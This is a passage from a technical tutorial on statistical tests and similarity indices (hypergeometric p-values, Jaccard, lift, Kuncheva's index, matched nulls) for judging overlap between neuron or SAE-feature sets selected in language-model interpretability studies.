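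The functions for Fisher's exact test in R and Python are two-sided by default. A two-sided test also counts small overlaps that are at least as improbable as the observed one. This doesn't change the p-value for the Gemma comparison, because the main smaller overlap is zero, which has a probability of 0.9998 and is therefore not counted. For larger sets, it can change the conclusion. If two sets of 100 neurons out of 768 share 19, the one-sided p-value is 0.045 and the two-sided p-value is 0.078.

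A researcher who suspects that two tasks use different units can look at the lower tail, the probability of an overlap of x or less. In the 768-neuron pool, the probability of sharing 7 or fewer out of 100 is 0.033, and the probability of sharing none is 3 × 10⁻⁷. Antverg and Belinkov write that another of their ranking methods gave almost no overlap between languages. Taken literally, that would mean the method somehow picks different neurons for each language, since even random picks would share about 13.

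When small sets are drawn from a large pool, the lower tail can't show that they overlap less than chance would predict, because even an empty overlap is likely by chance. Gemma's 8 neurons for BioASQ and 4 for NQ-Open have none in common, but neither would two random sets of these sizes 99.99% of the time. An empty overlap has a lower-tail p-value below 0.05 only when the expected overlap is at least about 3. With 348,160 neurons and two sets of equal size, each set would need about 1,000.

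### Three or more sets

The expected overlap extends easily to m sets with sizes a₁, a₂, …, a_m. A given unit lands in set i with probability aᵢ/N, so it lands in all of them with the product of these probabilities. Summing over the N units in the pool gives an expected

N · (a₁/N) · (a₂/N) · … · (a_m/N)

units common to every set. Kalinka inferred this formula from the two-set case and confirmed it numerically, and Mao and Xue (2018), in *General hypergeometric distribution*, proved it.

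Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 neurons from three ranking methods applied to the same language, attribute and layer. The formula gives an expected overlap of 100³/768², or 1.695 neurons, and they report 1.69 from a longer calculation that counts all the possible selections. The three methods agreed on more neurons than this in each of the 156 combinations tested. Exceeding the expected overlap in a single combination would be weak evidence, because three random sets share two or more neurons about half the time, and a p-value below 0.05 requires at least five. Exceeding it in all 156 is far harder to attribute to chance, even though the combinations share a model and much of their text.

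#### The exact probability

The p-value for three sets needs one more step than for two. First find the probability that A and B share y units. Then treat those y units as a fixed set, and find the probability that C contains exactly x of them. Both steps use the two-set formula:

P(X = x) = Σ_y P(A and B share y) · P(C contains x of those y).

Kalinka's formula for three sets is equivalent to this sum, and each further set adds another nested sum. *Efficient Test and Visualization of Multi-Set Intersections* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2015) provides an R package, SuperExactTest, that calculates the exact probabilities. For m small sets in a large pool, the shortcut becomes the product of all the C(aᵢ, x) times (x!/Nˣ)^(m−1).

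A small p-value for three sets doesn't mean that all three are related. The null hypothesis is that every set is an independent draw, so a strong link between just two of them can be enough to make the p-value small. For example, neuron 4146 in layer 16 is in Gemma's sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ and in MedGemma's set for BioASQ. Three random sets of 10, 8 and 7 neurons would have a neuron in common with probability 4.6 × 10⁻⁹, but most of this apparent evidence comes from the overlap between the two Gemma sets, which share 4 neurons. Given those 4, the probability that MedGemma's 7 include at least one of them is 28/348,160, or 8 × 10⁻⁵.

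The second calculation is better for testing whether a new model shares a core of units found in earlier comparisons. It needs only the two-set test, with the known core as set A.

Cavus and colleagues also report that no neuron is in all three of Gemma's sets, and conclude that there is no universal H-Neuron. Random sets of these sizes would share 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ neurons on average, so we would expect no common neuron under the random-selection null. The absence of one is evidence against the procedure finding the same neurons on every dataset, but the hypergeometric test can't measure how strong that evidence is.

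#### Units that appear in some of the sets

Researchers often report units that recur in several sets without being in all of them. Mao and Xue give formulas for the expected number of units that appear in exactly t sets, or in at least t. When all m sets have the same size a, the expected number in exactly t sets is

N · C(m, t) · (a/N)ᵗ · (1 − a/N)ᵐ⁻ᵗ.

For three random sets of 100 neurons out of 768, this gives 34 neurons in exactly two sets, compared with 1.7 in all three. The expected number of neurons in at least three sets grows quickly as sets are added. Antverg and Belinkov worked with nine languages, and nine random sets of 100 would have about 78 such neurons. Chance alone would therefore produce an impressive-looking list of 78 neurons "shared by at least three languages".

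### Getting the right number out of software

Both of the usual statistics packages can calculate the p-value in one line. The first line below is for SciPy, a Python library, and the second is for R:

```
hypergeom.sf(x - 1, N, a, b)
phyper(x - 1, a, N - a, b, lower.tail = FALSE)
```

SciPy defines the survival function, sf, as one minus the cumulative probability, so sf(x) is the probability of an overlap strictly greater than x. The probability of an overlap of at least x is therefore sf(x − 1). The R Project's *The Hypergeometric Distribution* defines the upper tail the same way. Calling either function at x leaves out the probability of the observed overlap, which is usually the largest term in the sum.

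The resulting error is very large when the sets are small. For the 3 neurons that Gemma and MedGemma share, the computed probability is 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ instead of 4.2 × 10⁻¹³, about 58,000 times too small. For the single neuron that TriviaQA and NQ-Open share, it is 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴.

In *Off by one bug in Scipy.stats.hypergeom*, josef.pktd (2010) replied to a user who had reported this mistake as a bug. The user wanted the probability of drawing at least 4 marked items when taking 10 from 50, of which 5 were marked. The correct answer is 0.0041, but sf(4) returned 0.00012, the probability of drawing all 5. The user had realised before the reply that the function was correct. The card game is a convenient test for new code. With N = 20, a = b = 3 and x = 2, the result should be 0.046. If it is 0.0009, the code is leaving out the probability of the observed overlap.

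The order of the arguments is another source of error, because SciPy and R use the same letters for different quantities. SciPy calls the pool size M and the number of units drawn N. In R, n is the number of units outside set A, so the correct value is the pool size minus a. Passing the full pool size instead increases the pool by a. This makes little difference with 9 neurons out of 348,160, but with 100 out of 768 it lowers the expected overlap from 13.0 to 11.5. Swapping a and b has no effect in SciPy, but in R n must also change to the pool size minus b.

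Subtracting a cumulative probability from 1 also loses accuracy when the p-value is very small, because standard 64-bit numbers just below 1 are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. A p-value of 4.2 × 10⁻¹³ keeps about three correct digits, while 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ is rounded to zero. The user in the 2010 exchange had this problem too, getting −4.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ instead of zero for the probability of more than 5 marked items. The survival function avoids the subtraction where possible and, according to SciPy's documentation, is sometimes more accurate than 1 − cdf.

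For larger sets, even a correctly computed p-value can be too small to store. If two sets of 1,000 neurons out of 348,160 have 300 in common, the p-value is around 10⁻⁵²¹, far below the smallest positive number that the 64-bit format can hold, about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. The software then returns zero, although no overlap that could occur has a p-value of zero. Working with logarithms throughout, using logsf in SciPy or log.p = TRUE in R, avoids this problem. In this example the natural logarithm of the p-value is about −1,200, and dividing it by 2.303 gives the power of ten.

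## Measuring the size of the overlap

A p-value depends on the sizes of the sets and the pool as well as the size of the overlap, so a separate measure is needed to show how much two sets have in common. If two sets of 2 neurons, drawn from a pool of 348,160, match completely, the p-value is 1.65 × 10⁻¹¹. Two sets of 1,000 neurons from the same pool with only 300 in common have a p-value of about 10⁻⁵²¹. The second pair shares a much smaller proportion of its neurons, but its overlap is far less likely to occur by chance because the sets are larger.

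### The Jaccard index

The usual choice is the Jaccard index, the overlap divided by the number of distinct units:

J = x / (a + b − x).

The Jaccard index, J, runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Some papers call it intersection over union (IoU) or the Tanimoto coefficient. The set of 9 Gemma neurons and the set of 7 MedGemma neurons have 3 in common and contain 13 distinct neurons in total, so J is 3/13, or 0.23.

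J is lower than many readers expect. If two sets of equal size share a fraction f of their units, J is f/(2 − f). Sets that share half their units therefore have a J of 0.33, and a J of 0.5 means the sets share two thirds of theirs.

#### The value expected by chance

Two random sets of k units share k²/N on average. Putting this into the definition gives

(k²/N) / (2k − k²/N) = k / (2N − k).

For sets of different sizes, the same step gives a chance value of ab / (N(a + b) − ab). This value depends heavily on each set's share of the pool. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) studies an SAE that adds random noise before it picks the 256 most active of its 2,048 features. Two passes of the same token through the encoder gave selections with a J between 0.075 and 0.29, depending on the model. The chance value is 256/3,840, or 0.067, so the lowest result is barely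 above chance. With sets of 10 neurons from a pool of 348,160, a J of 0.075 would be about 5,000 times the chance value.

The formula gives a value slightly below the average J because it calculates J from the average overlap. Each additional shared unit raises the numerator of J and lowers the denominator, so large overlaps pull the average up by more than small ones pull it down. In the game with 20 cards and hands of three, one match gives a J of 0.2, two give 0.5 and three give 1. Weighting these by their probabilities gives an average of 0.095, while the formula gives 3/37, or 0.081. For two sets of 100 neurons out of 768, the average is 0.0699 and the formula gives 0.0696, a negligible difference.

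When the sets are tiny and the pool is huge, almost every random draw shares either no units or one. The exact average is then the formula's value multiplied by (a + b)/(a + b − 1). For Gemma and MedGemma this factor is 16/15, which raises the chance value from 1.13 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.21 × 10⁻⁵.

The formula is exact under a slightly different null. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, let every unit enter the first set with probability p and the second with probability q, independently, so the set sizes vary from draw to draw. A unit in at least one set is then in both with probability pq/(p + q − pq), which they prove is the expected J. With p = q = k/N, this equals k/(2N − k).

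#### Sets of different sizes

J can reach 1 only if the sets have the same size. The overlap can't exceed the smaller set, so the highest possible J is the smaller size divided by the larger. The two prompts that Vaddi and Vaddi tried on Nemotron-Mini-4B selected 131 and 55 neurons. Even if all 55 were among the 131, J would be 0.42, and a reader who didn't know the sizes might mistake that for moderate disagreement.

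The overlap coefficient is x, the number of shared units, divided by the size of the smaller set. It equals 1 whenever the larger set contains all of the smaller one, whereas the Jaccard index J can't reach 1 if the sets differ in size. For Gemma and MedGemma, the overlap coefficient is 3/7, or 0.43, while J is 0.23 out of a possible 0.78.

A large second set inflates the overlap coefficient, whose average under random selection is the larger set's size divided by N. If 10 neurons were compared with a random set of 384 from a pool of 768, the coefficient would average 0.5, while J would be about 0.013. The coefficient is also very coarse when the smaller set is tiny. MedGemma's set for NQ-Open has two neurons, so any comparison with it can only give 0, 0.5 or 1. For sets of unequal size, reporting both fractions, such as 3 of 9 and 3 of 7, is clearest.

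#### Recovering the count from a printed index

Solving the definition for x gives

x = J(a + b) / (1 + J).

A printed J is usually rounded, so the result is rarely a whole number. Rounding it to the nearest whole number was enough for the two sets of 10 attention heads, but isn't reliable for larger sets.

The surest method is to convert both ends of the range the printed value could represent. For two sets of 100, a J printed as 0.05 could be anything from 0.045 to 0.055, which corresponds to overlaps from 8.6 to 10.4, so the true count could be 9 or 10. Two decimal places are always enough to identify the count if the set sizes add up to 100 or less, and three are enough up to about 1,000.

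An average J is harder to interpret because it may not match any single overlap. Baker and Li average J over many tokens, so converting their values gives only a typical number of shared features.

### Lift

Because the chance value of J varies so much, some researchers report lift, which is the observed J divided by the value expected under random selection. A lift of 1 means no more overlap than chance. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, used lift to study a common way of rating SAE features. One language model writes a description of each feature, and another tests how well the description predicts when the feature is active. They ranked the features by score and compared the top k before and after changing some part of the procedure. Lift made the results comparable across experiments with different numbers of rated features.

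For two sets of size k, lift reaches its maximum when the sets are identical:

(2N − k) / k.

This cap makes lift hard to interpret. On Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, van der Ben and colleagues compared the top ten features after rewording the descriptions. For one type of score, the lift was 43.76 (the running text has 43.87). The upper end of its confidence interval is 49.80, which is the cap for a pool of 254 features. Dividing the lift by the cap gives an average J of 0.88, which is nearly perfect agreement. Each description had four versions, which makes six pairs, and the only result that gives this average is two pairs with identical top tens and four pairs that shared nine features of ten.

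The cap changes with both k and the pool. With the top 20 features, the lift for the same comparison fell to 21.72, about half its earlier value, but the cap also fell, to 24.40, so J rose slightly to 0.89. The corresponding lift on Pythia-160M was 42.87, almost the same as the earlier Apertus value, but the pool had 267 features and the cap was 52.40, so J was only 0.82. Correcting for pool size hid this difference, which J shows.

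In a pool of 348,160, the cap for sets of 10 is about 69,600. The lift for Gemma and MedGemma is about 20,400, or 19,100 with the exact chance value. Nearly all of this lift comes from the size of the pool, since even a single shared neuron would have given a lift of about 5,900.

For the same reason, no fixed threshold for lift can suit every study. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend treating a feature ranking with a lift below 2 as close to chance. In their pool of 254, the top ten features reach this threshold with a J of 0.04, which corresponds to less than one shared feature. In a pool of 348,160, two sets of 10 that share one neuron have a lift of about 3,700, so any overlap passes the threshold.

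### Indices that correct for chance

Subtracting the chance value avoids the moving cap. Kuncheva (2007), in *A stability index for feature selection*, proposed an index for two sets of the same size k:

(x − k²/N) / (k − k²/N).

The numerator is the overlap minus its chance value, and the denominator is the largest possible overlap minus the same chance value. The index is 1 for identical sets, 0 on average for random sets and negative for sets that share less than expected by chance. The top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and the top 100 in French, both from a pool of 768, share 70 neurons and score 0.66. The uncorrected fraction is 0.70, so the correction is small even though 13 shared neurons would be expected by chance.

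Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, generalised this to any number of sets of any sizes. Their measure looks at each unit's selection across the sets, where a unit that is always selected or never selected has a variance of zero. It then compares the average variance with the variance that random selection would produce. For two sets, it reduces to

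1 − (a + b − 2x) / ((a + b)(1 − (a + b)/(2N))),

which equals Kuncheva's index when a = b. For Gemma and MedGemma it is 0.375. This is the same, to three decimal places, as 2x/(a + b), a simple ratio known as the Dice coefficient. With sets this small, there is almost no chance overlap to subtract. The correction matters when each set takes up a noticeable share of the pool, as with Baker and Li's 256 features out of 2,048.

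Another approach is to measure how strongly membership of one set predicts membership of the other. Mainali and colleagues (2022), in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, work with ecological data, in which the sets are the sites where each of two species lives. They object that J depends on how common the species are, and add a parameter α to the hypergeometric formula instead:

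P(X = x) is proportional to C(a, x) · C(N − a, b − x) · e^(αx).

An α of 0 corresponds to ordinary random selection. A positive α makes larger overlaps more likely, and a negative α makes them less likely. The index is the value of α at which the expected overlap equals the observed one. It is close to the logarithm of the odds ratio, which is a unit's odds of being in the second set if it is in the first, divided by its odds if it isn't.

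For Gemma and MedGemma, α is about 10.6, so being in one set multiplies a neuron's odds of being in the other by about 41,000. With a single shared neuron, α would have been about 8.9. Doubling the pool without changing the other counts would add 0.7 to α in either case, so α is better suited to comparing overlaps within one pool than across studies with very different pools. It also becomes infinite when the overlap is zero or as large as it can be, so software has to impose a limit.

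### Testing the index itself

The paper by Chung and colleagues is mainly about a significance test for J, which they also developed for species and sites. The test subtracts the expected J from the observed J and determines how often two independent sets would produce a difference at least as large in either direction. They provide an exact calculation, two faster algorithms and a normal approximation.

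If the sizes of the sets are fixed, none of this is necessary. J then depends only on x and rises with it, so the probability of a J at least as large as the observed one equals the hypergeometric p-value. The test by Chung and colleagues gives a different answer because their null lets the sizes vary. For Gemma and MedGemma, the hypergeometric p-value is 4.2 × 10⁻¹³, whereas the probability of a J of at least 3/13 under their null is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸.

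Almost all of that probability comes from draws in which the sets are very small. If they share one neuron and have at most three others between them, J is at least 0.25, which counts as more extreme than sharing 3 out of 13. Varying sizes are realistic for an L1 probe, but a researcher would hardly regard one shared neuron as a larger overlap than three, so fixing the sizes at their observed values gives a more useful comparison.

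The normal approximation fails here. It puts the observed J about 270 standard deviations above its chance value, implying a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰⁰. Chung and colleagues derive it for large pools, but a large pool isn't enough if the expected overlap is far below 1. Their printed p-value formula, 2φ(z) − 1, also gives one minus the p-value when z is positive, so a strong overlap would appear to have a p-value near 1.

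### The same index for very different overlaps

In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) looked for SAE features that could help select training data. They ran two sets of instructions and responses, UltraChat and Alpaca, through Gemma 3 12B and an SAE with 65,536 features. For each dataset, they ranked the features by average activation, multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder vector and divided by a measure of how much its activation varies. The two top-100 lists contained 155 distinct features, so 200 − 155 = 45 were in both. Two random sets of 100 features would share 0.15 on average.

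The resulting J is 45/155, or 0.290. Gemma has 10 neurons for TriviaQA and 8 for BioASQ, with 4 in common, so their J is 4/14, or 0.286. The upper end of Baker and Li's range is also 0.29.

| | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA and BioASQ | UltraChat and Alpaca | Baker and Li, highest J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set sizes | 10 and 8 | 100 and 100 | 256 and 256 |
| Pool | 348,160 | 65,536 | 2,048 |
| Shared | 4 | 45 | about 115 |
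| Expected by chance | 0.00023 | 0.15 | 32 |
| J | 0.286 | 0.290 | 0.29 |
| Lift | 22,400 | 380 | 4.4 |
| Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown's measure | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Log-odds index α | 10.9 | 6.9 | 2.3 |

J is the same for all three overlaps. The chance-corrected measure is similar across them but lower for the last one, where random selection accounts for more than a quarter of the shared features. Lift and α differ widely across the three because both depend strongly on the pool.

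Ranking the overlaps by p-value gives yet another order. The p-value is 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the Gemma neurons and about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰⁴ for the instruction datasets, even though lift is much higher for the neurons. The estimate of J is also much steadier for the datasets, which share 45 features. Losing one shared feature would lower J from 0.290 to 0.282, whereas losing one of the four shared neurons would lower it from 0.286 to 0.2.

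Swift and Psounis report the overlap for several values of k, so readers can see how the choice of measure changes the pattern within a single study.

| k | Shared | J | Lift | Kuncheva's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 26,213 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 13,106 | 1 |
| 50 | 33 | 0.49 | 1,291 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 45 | 0.29 | 380 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 53 | 0.15 | 100 | 0.26 |
| 500 | 207 | 0.26 | 68 | 0.41 |
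| 1,000 | 643 | 0.47 | 62 | 0.64 |

J and Kuncheva's index fall until k reaches 200 and then recover. Swift and Psounis note the same pattern in the fraction of features shared. Lift falls with every increase in k. It halves even between the top 5 and the top 10, although the two datasets agree completely at both cutoffs. A reader who saw only the lifts would conclude that agreement keeps weakening as the lists get longer.

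Lift is also the most sensitive of these measures to a miscounted pool. If only 10,000 of the 65,536 features were ever active on both datasets, the lift for the top 100 would drop from 380 to 58, while Kuncheva's index would change from 0.449 to 0.444. J would stay the same because it doesn't use N.

### An index below its chance value

A J close to zero can be lower than expected by chance if the sets are large enough. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) searched three language models for feedforward neurons that specialise in English, computer code, Spanish or Chinese, taking the top 2% of all neurons for each domain. The highest J for any pair of domains was 0.0029, and they describe the sets as essentially disjoint.

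Two random sets that each contain 2% of the pool would have a J of about 0.010 (0.02/1.98). Mistral-7B has 458,752 feedforward neurons, so 2% is 9,175 neurons, and two random sets of that size would share about 183. The Spanish and Chinese sets in this model have a J of 0.0029, which corresponds to about 53 shared neurons. This is nearly ten standard deviations below the expected number, so the two sets overlap less than random ones would.

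But the way the sets are defined reduces their overlap. Armstrong and colleagues measured each neuron's average activity in every domain, ignoring its sign. They then divided the neuron's activity in each domain by its total across all four to get its share for that domain, and ranked the neurons by share. The four shares add up to 1, so a neuron with a high share for Spanish has less left for Chinese, a constraint that random selection doesn't have.

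The constraint that a neuron's shares sum to 1 can produce a J of zero without any specialisation. Suppose a neuron's activity in each domain were an independent random number from an exponential distribution. The top 2% for a domain would then be the neurons with a share above 0.73. No neuron can have two shares that large, so every pair of sets would have a J of 0. If the activities instead differed only by small, normally distributed noise, J would still be below 0.001. Either figure is a better baseline for these sets than 0.010.

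Armstrong and colleagues also applied the method to four academic subject areas: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. Five of the six pairs had a J of at most 0.0015 in every model. But no neuron had a share above 60% for any subject, and switching off the top neurons for one subject didn't selectively harm that subject. So sets can be almost disjoint by this definition even when the model has no separate groups of neurons for the domains. The evidence for specialised language neurons must therefore come from the same experiments on the language sets, where switching off the neurons for one domain mainly harmed that domain.

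The remaining pair, biomedicine and elementary science, had a J between 0.0115 and 0.0162. Armstrong and colleagues call this a modest elevation and attribute it to the biology questions in both areas. It is only slightly above the 0.010 expected by chance, but the sets are defined in a way that works against overlap, so it is stronger evidence of shared neurons than the comparison with random selection suggests.

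## Choosing a fairer null than random selection

The way a study defines its sets can reduce their overlap, as it did for the Spanish and Chinese neurons, or increase it. A procedure that favours highly active units, or units in a few layers, will return overlapping sets for almost any pair of tasks, and the hypergeometric test will give a tiny p-value each time. That p-value shows that the sets were not independent uniform draws, but not that the tasks have anything in common.

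A fairer null has the same preferences as the selection procedure, so only overlap beyond what those preferences produce counts as evidence.

### How a procedure can favour the same units

The L1 probe from the hallucination study shows how a preference can arise. Let s_ij be the score of neuron j on answer i, let y_i be 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a faithful one, and let ȳ be the average label. Starting from zero weights, neuron j can get a non-zero weight only if

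|Σ_i (y_i − ȳ) s_ij| > λ,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the labels have nothing to do with the neuron, this sum is zero on average, but its typical size is proportional to the spread of the neuron's scores. Suppose that λ is four standard deviations from zero for one neuron, and two for another whose scores vary twice as much. The first crosses the threshold by luck with probability 0.00006 and the second with probability 0.046, about 700 times as often.

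Rescaling every neuron's scores to the same spread before fitting would remove this preference. Cavus and colleagues do not describe doing this, and they gave the probe all the neurons without filtering by variance. The score also grows with the length of a neuron's output column, which Gemma and MedGemma both inherited from the pretrained checkpoint. The two probes may therefore favour the same neurons for reasons unrelated to hallucination.

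Ranking units by raw activity creates a more obvious preference. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B exam questions from 14 subjects and listed the 500 neurons in each layer with the highest average activation for each subject. In layer 5, the lists overlapped heavily for nearly all pairs of subjects. In layers 15 and 25, related subjects shared more neurons than unrelated ones, and in layer 35 the overlap rose again for subjects in general.

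Each layer of this model has 11,008 feedforward neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share about 23. Even an overlap of 50 would be six standard deviations above that, so almost any pair of subjects in layer 5 would overlap significantly under the hypergeometric test. Pan and colleagues attribute the sharing across dissimilar subjects to common computational components. But they rank neurons for each subject without comparing that subject with anything else, so the shared neurons may simply be highly active on all text.

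### How strong the preference would have to be

A preference for some units has much the same effect as a smaller pool. Suppose that unit i accounts for a fraction w_i of all selections in the long run, and that both searches have the same preferences. A set of a units then contains unit i with probability of about a·w_i, and a set of b units contains it with probability of about b·w_i. Adding the product over all units gives an expected overlap of ab Σ w_i². Under uniform selection it is ab/N, so the effective pool is

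N_eff = 1 / Σ w_i².

If all the fractions are equal, N_eff is N. Otherwise it is smaller, and a few heavily favoured units can make it much smaller. If half of all selections came from 250 of Gemma's 348,160 neurons, with the rest spread evenly, N_eff would be about 1,000.

The table recalculates the p-values from the hallucination study for smaller pools. These pools are illustrations, not estimates of the true one.

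| Pool | Gemma TriviaQA and MedGemma BioASQ: 3 shared (9 and 7) | Gemma TriviaQA and BioASQ: 4 shared (10 and 8) | Gemma TriviaQA and NQ-Open: 1 shared (10 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 348,160 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.35 |

The overlap between Gemma and MedGemma could remain significant even if selection strongly favoured some neurons. Its p-value rises above 0.05 only if the effective pool has 64 neurons or fewer. The single neuron that TriviaQA and NQ-Open share is much weaker evidence, because its p-value rises above 0.05 once the pool falls below about 800. Cavus and colleagues either call each overlap significant or give its p-value, but they don't distinguish the stronger evidence from the weaker.

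The study doesn't show where the effective pool lies. Its only null for overlap is random selection from all 348,160 neurons, and it reports no label-permutation null. Cavus and colleagues drew random neurons from the same layers as the selected ones, but only as a baseline for interventions.

### Redrawing units or reshuffling labels

Biologists face the same choice of null when they test whether a set of genes responds to a disease. Their data form a table with a row for each tissue sample, or subject, and a column for each gene. *A Biological Evaluation of Six Gene Set Analysis Methods* describes Goeman and Bühlmann's distinction between tests that resample genes and tests that resample subjects.

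Gene sampling usually goes with a competitive null, under which the genes in the set respond no more than other genes. The hypergeometric test is of this kind, as Bessarabova and colleagues note. Subject sampling usually goes with a self-contained null, under which none of the genes in the set responds to the disease. In a language model, the units correspond to the genes and the labelled answers to the subjects, so a researcher can either draw new units or keep the units and shuffle the labels.

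Goeman and Bühlmann object to gene sampling mainly because it wrongly treats genes as independent. According to *Fifteen Years of Gene Set Analysis for High-Throughput Genomic Data*, subject sampling assumes only that the subjects are independent, and allows the genes within each subject to be correlated. Shuffling labels has the same advantage for models, because every neuron keeps its layer, its scores, their spread and its correlations with other neurons. Shuffling also corresponds to a study that someone could repeat, since a researcher can collect new questions for Gemma but can't give the model a new random set of neurons.

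One objection to the self-contained null, reported in *Integrative set enrichment testing for multiple omics platforms*, is that it is too easy to reject, since one responsive gene may be enough. *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis*, which reviews comparisons of the two kinds of test, notes that self-contained tests generally have more power, which is partly the same property as being easy to reject. For the hallucination probes, an AUROC of 0.955 already shows that the labels are related to some neurons' activity, so testing whether the labels matter at all would add nothing. The comparison between real and shuffled labels therefore has to use the overlap itself.

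Gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA), a standard method in biology, makes a similar combination. As *Pathway Analysis of Expression Data* explains, GSEA ranks all the genes by how much they differ between two groups of subjects, measures how the members of a set are spread through the ranking, and recalculates this measure with shuffled group labels. A researcher could treat Gemma's 9 neurons as the set and check where they fall in a ranking of all of MedGemma's neurons. This avoids the cutoff in MedGemma, so a neuron that narrowly missed selection there would still affect the result.

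#### Checking what a permutation test permutes

A permutation test may use the same random-selection null as the hypergeometric test. Zhong, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Cohort Transcriptomic Integration Identifies Overlapping Immune and Antigen-Presentation Features*, compared the genes that change in Alzheimer's disease with those that change in Hashimoto's thyroiditis, an autoimmune disease of the thyroid. The two lists had 499 genes in common, against 471.5 expected by chance. The hypergeometric p-value was 0.070 and the permutation p-value 0.069. The permutation test drew 10,000 random gene sets of the right size from the pool, so it only simulated the hypergeometric calculation. The close agreement confirms the arithmetic but isn't independent support for the null.

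A shuffle can also fail to change anything. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, proposed three baselines for matching SAE features between models trained on different languages. The first shuffles the order of one model's features before the matching. As described, this would have no effect, because the matching algorithm finds the same best pairs in any order. The second shuffles the sentences in one model's record, which breaks the link under test. The third matches a model to a reordered copy of itself, which gives the maximum score rather than a chance score.

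### Nulls that redraw the units

#### A restricted pool

The simplest correction is to keep the uniform draw but restrict it to eligible units, which requires one pass over the data to find the active ones. This null excludes units that could not have been selected, but it doesn't account for eligible units that were unlikely to be selected. It gives a neuron that barely varies the same chance as one that varies enormously.

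#### Draws matched by layer

If both procedures favour late layers, the units they select will be concentrated in a small part of the model. To allow for this, the researcher counts how many units of set B are in each layer, draws the same number at random from each, and records the overlap with set A. Repeating this many times gives the distribution. The expected overlap doesn't need simulation:

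Σ_l a_l b_l / N_l,

where a_l and b_l are the numbers of selected units in layer l and N_l is the number of eligible units in it.

For the overlap between Gemma and MedGemma, the size of a layer limits how much this correction can matter. In the most extreme case, all 9 neurons from one model and all 7 from the other would be in a single layer of 10,240, and the p-value would be 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. The three shared neurons are in three different layers, so the matched p-value must be lower than that. A preference for certain layers therefore can't explain the overlap by itself.

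Layer matching takes almost no extra work once the researcher has the addresses of the selected units. It doesn't account for any preference for some units over others within a layer, which matters because Pan and colleagues found their large overlaps within single layers.

#### Draws matched by firing rate or variance

The same method works with groups based on activity:

1. Measure each unit's activity on the text from both datasets without using the labels. Firing rate, the fraction of tokens on which a unit is active, suits SAE features. Variance suits neurons, which are rarely exactly zero in many models.
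2. Sort the units into groups with similar values, within each layer if the procedure also favours certain layers.
3. Replace each unit in set B with a random unit from its group, without choosing any unit twice.
4. Count the overlap with set A, and repeat.

If the 9 and 7 neurons all came from the 1% of neurons with the highest variance, the matched pool would have about 3,500 neurons and the p-value would be 4.2 × 10⁻⁷, a million times the published value.

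The result can depend on the width of the groups. The top 1% may contain a few neurons that vary far more than the rest, and a uniform draw from the group would choose them too rarely. But if a group contains only one neuron, the draw always returns it, so a real overlap would also appear under the null. Reporting the result for several widths shows whether it depends on this choice.

Firing rates also affect comparisons of individual features. If two unrelated features each fire on 30% of tokens, the Jaccard index of the tokens on which they fire is about 0.18 by chance. If each fires on 1%, the index is about 0.005. A single threshold for a match would therefore favour common features.

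Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, used this index and a firing-rate-matched null to compare a standard SAE for the small model Pythia-70M with a more compact design. In the most compact version, each feature's decoder direction has 7 non-zero entries out of 512. This version scored 81% on a measure of novelty relative to the standard SAE, while two standard SAEs with different seeds scored 68%. Most of the apparent novelty appears without any change of design, so the difference between seeds is the more informative baseline.

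Mendoza-Smith describes the 81% as well above the firing-rate-matched null. That direction is surprising, because unrelated features with the same firing rates should rarely fire together, so they should look almost entirely novel. The experiment also compares the firing patterns of features, not the sets that a task selects. It therefore illustrates the need for rate matching but doesn't measure how much firing rates contribute to the overlap between selected sets.

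#### Weighted draws

A researcher can also give each unit its own chance of selection instead of sorting units into groups. Biologists do this to correct for gene length. In RNA sequencing, a long gene produces more fragments than a short one at the same level of activity, so changes in long genes are easier to detect. Gene sets with many long genes then tend to appear to respond, whatever the experiment tests. GOseq, an R package, estimates how the chance of detection depends on length and weights the random draws accordingly.

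For neurons, variance could replace length. The researcher runs the selection procedure on other tasks, fits a smooth curve for the chance of selection at each variance, and reads each neuron's weight off the curve. The ratio ω is the average weight of the units in set A divided by the average weight of the rest. In the urn model, each draw is ω times as likely to take a given unit in A as a given unit outside it.

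The overlap then follows Wallenius's noncentral hypergeometric distribution, which GOseq uses and SciPy provides as `nchypergeom_wallenius`. At ω = 1 it is the ordinary hypergeometric distribution. For small sets in a large pool, the expected overlap is about ωab/N, and the probability of sharing x units rises by a factor of about ωˣ. If Gemma's 9 neurons were each 10 times as likely to be selected as an average neuron (ω = 10), the p-value for sharing 3 would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, the same as for uniform selection from a pool a tenth of the size. ω would have to be about 350 to give the same p-value as uniform selection from a pool of 1,000.

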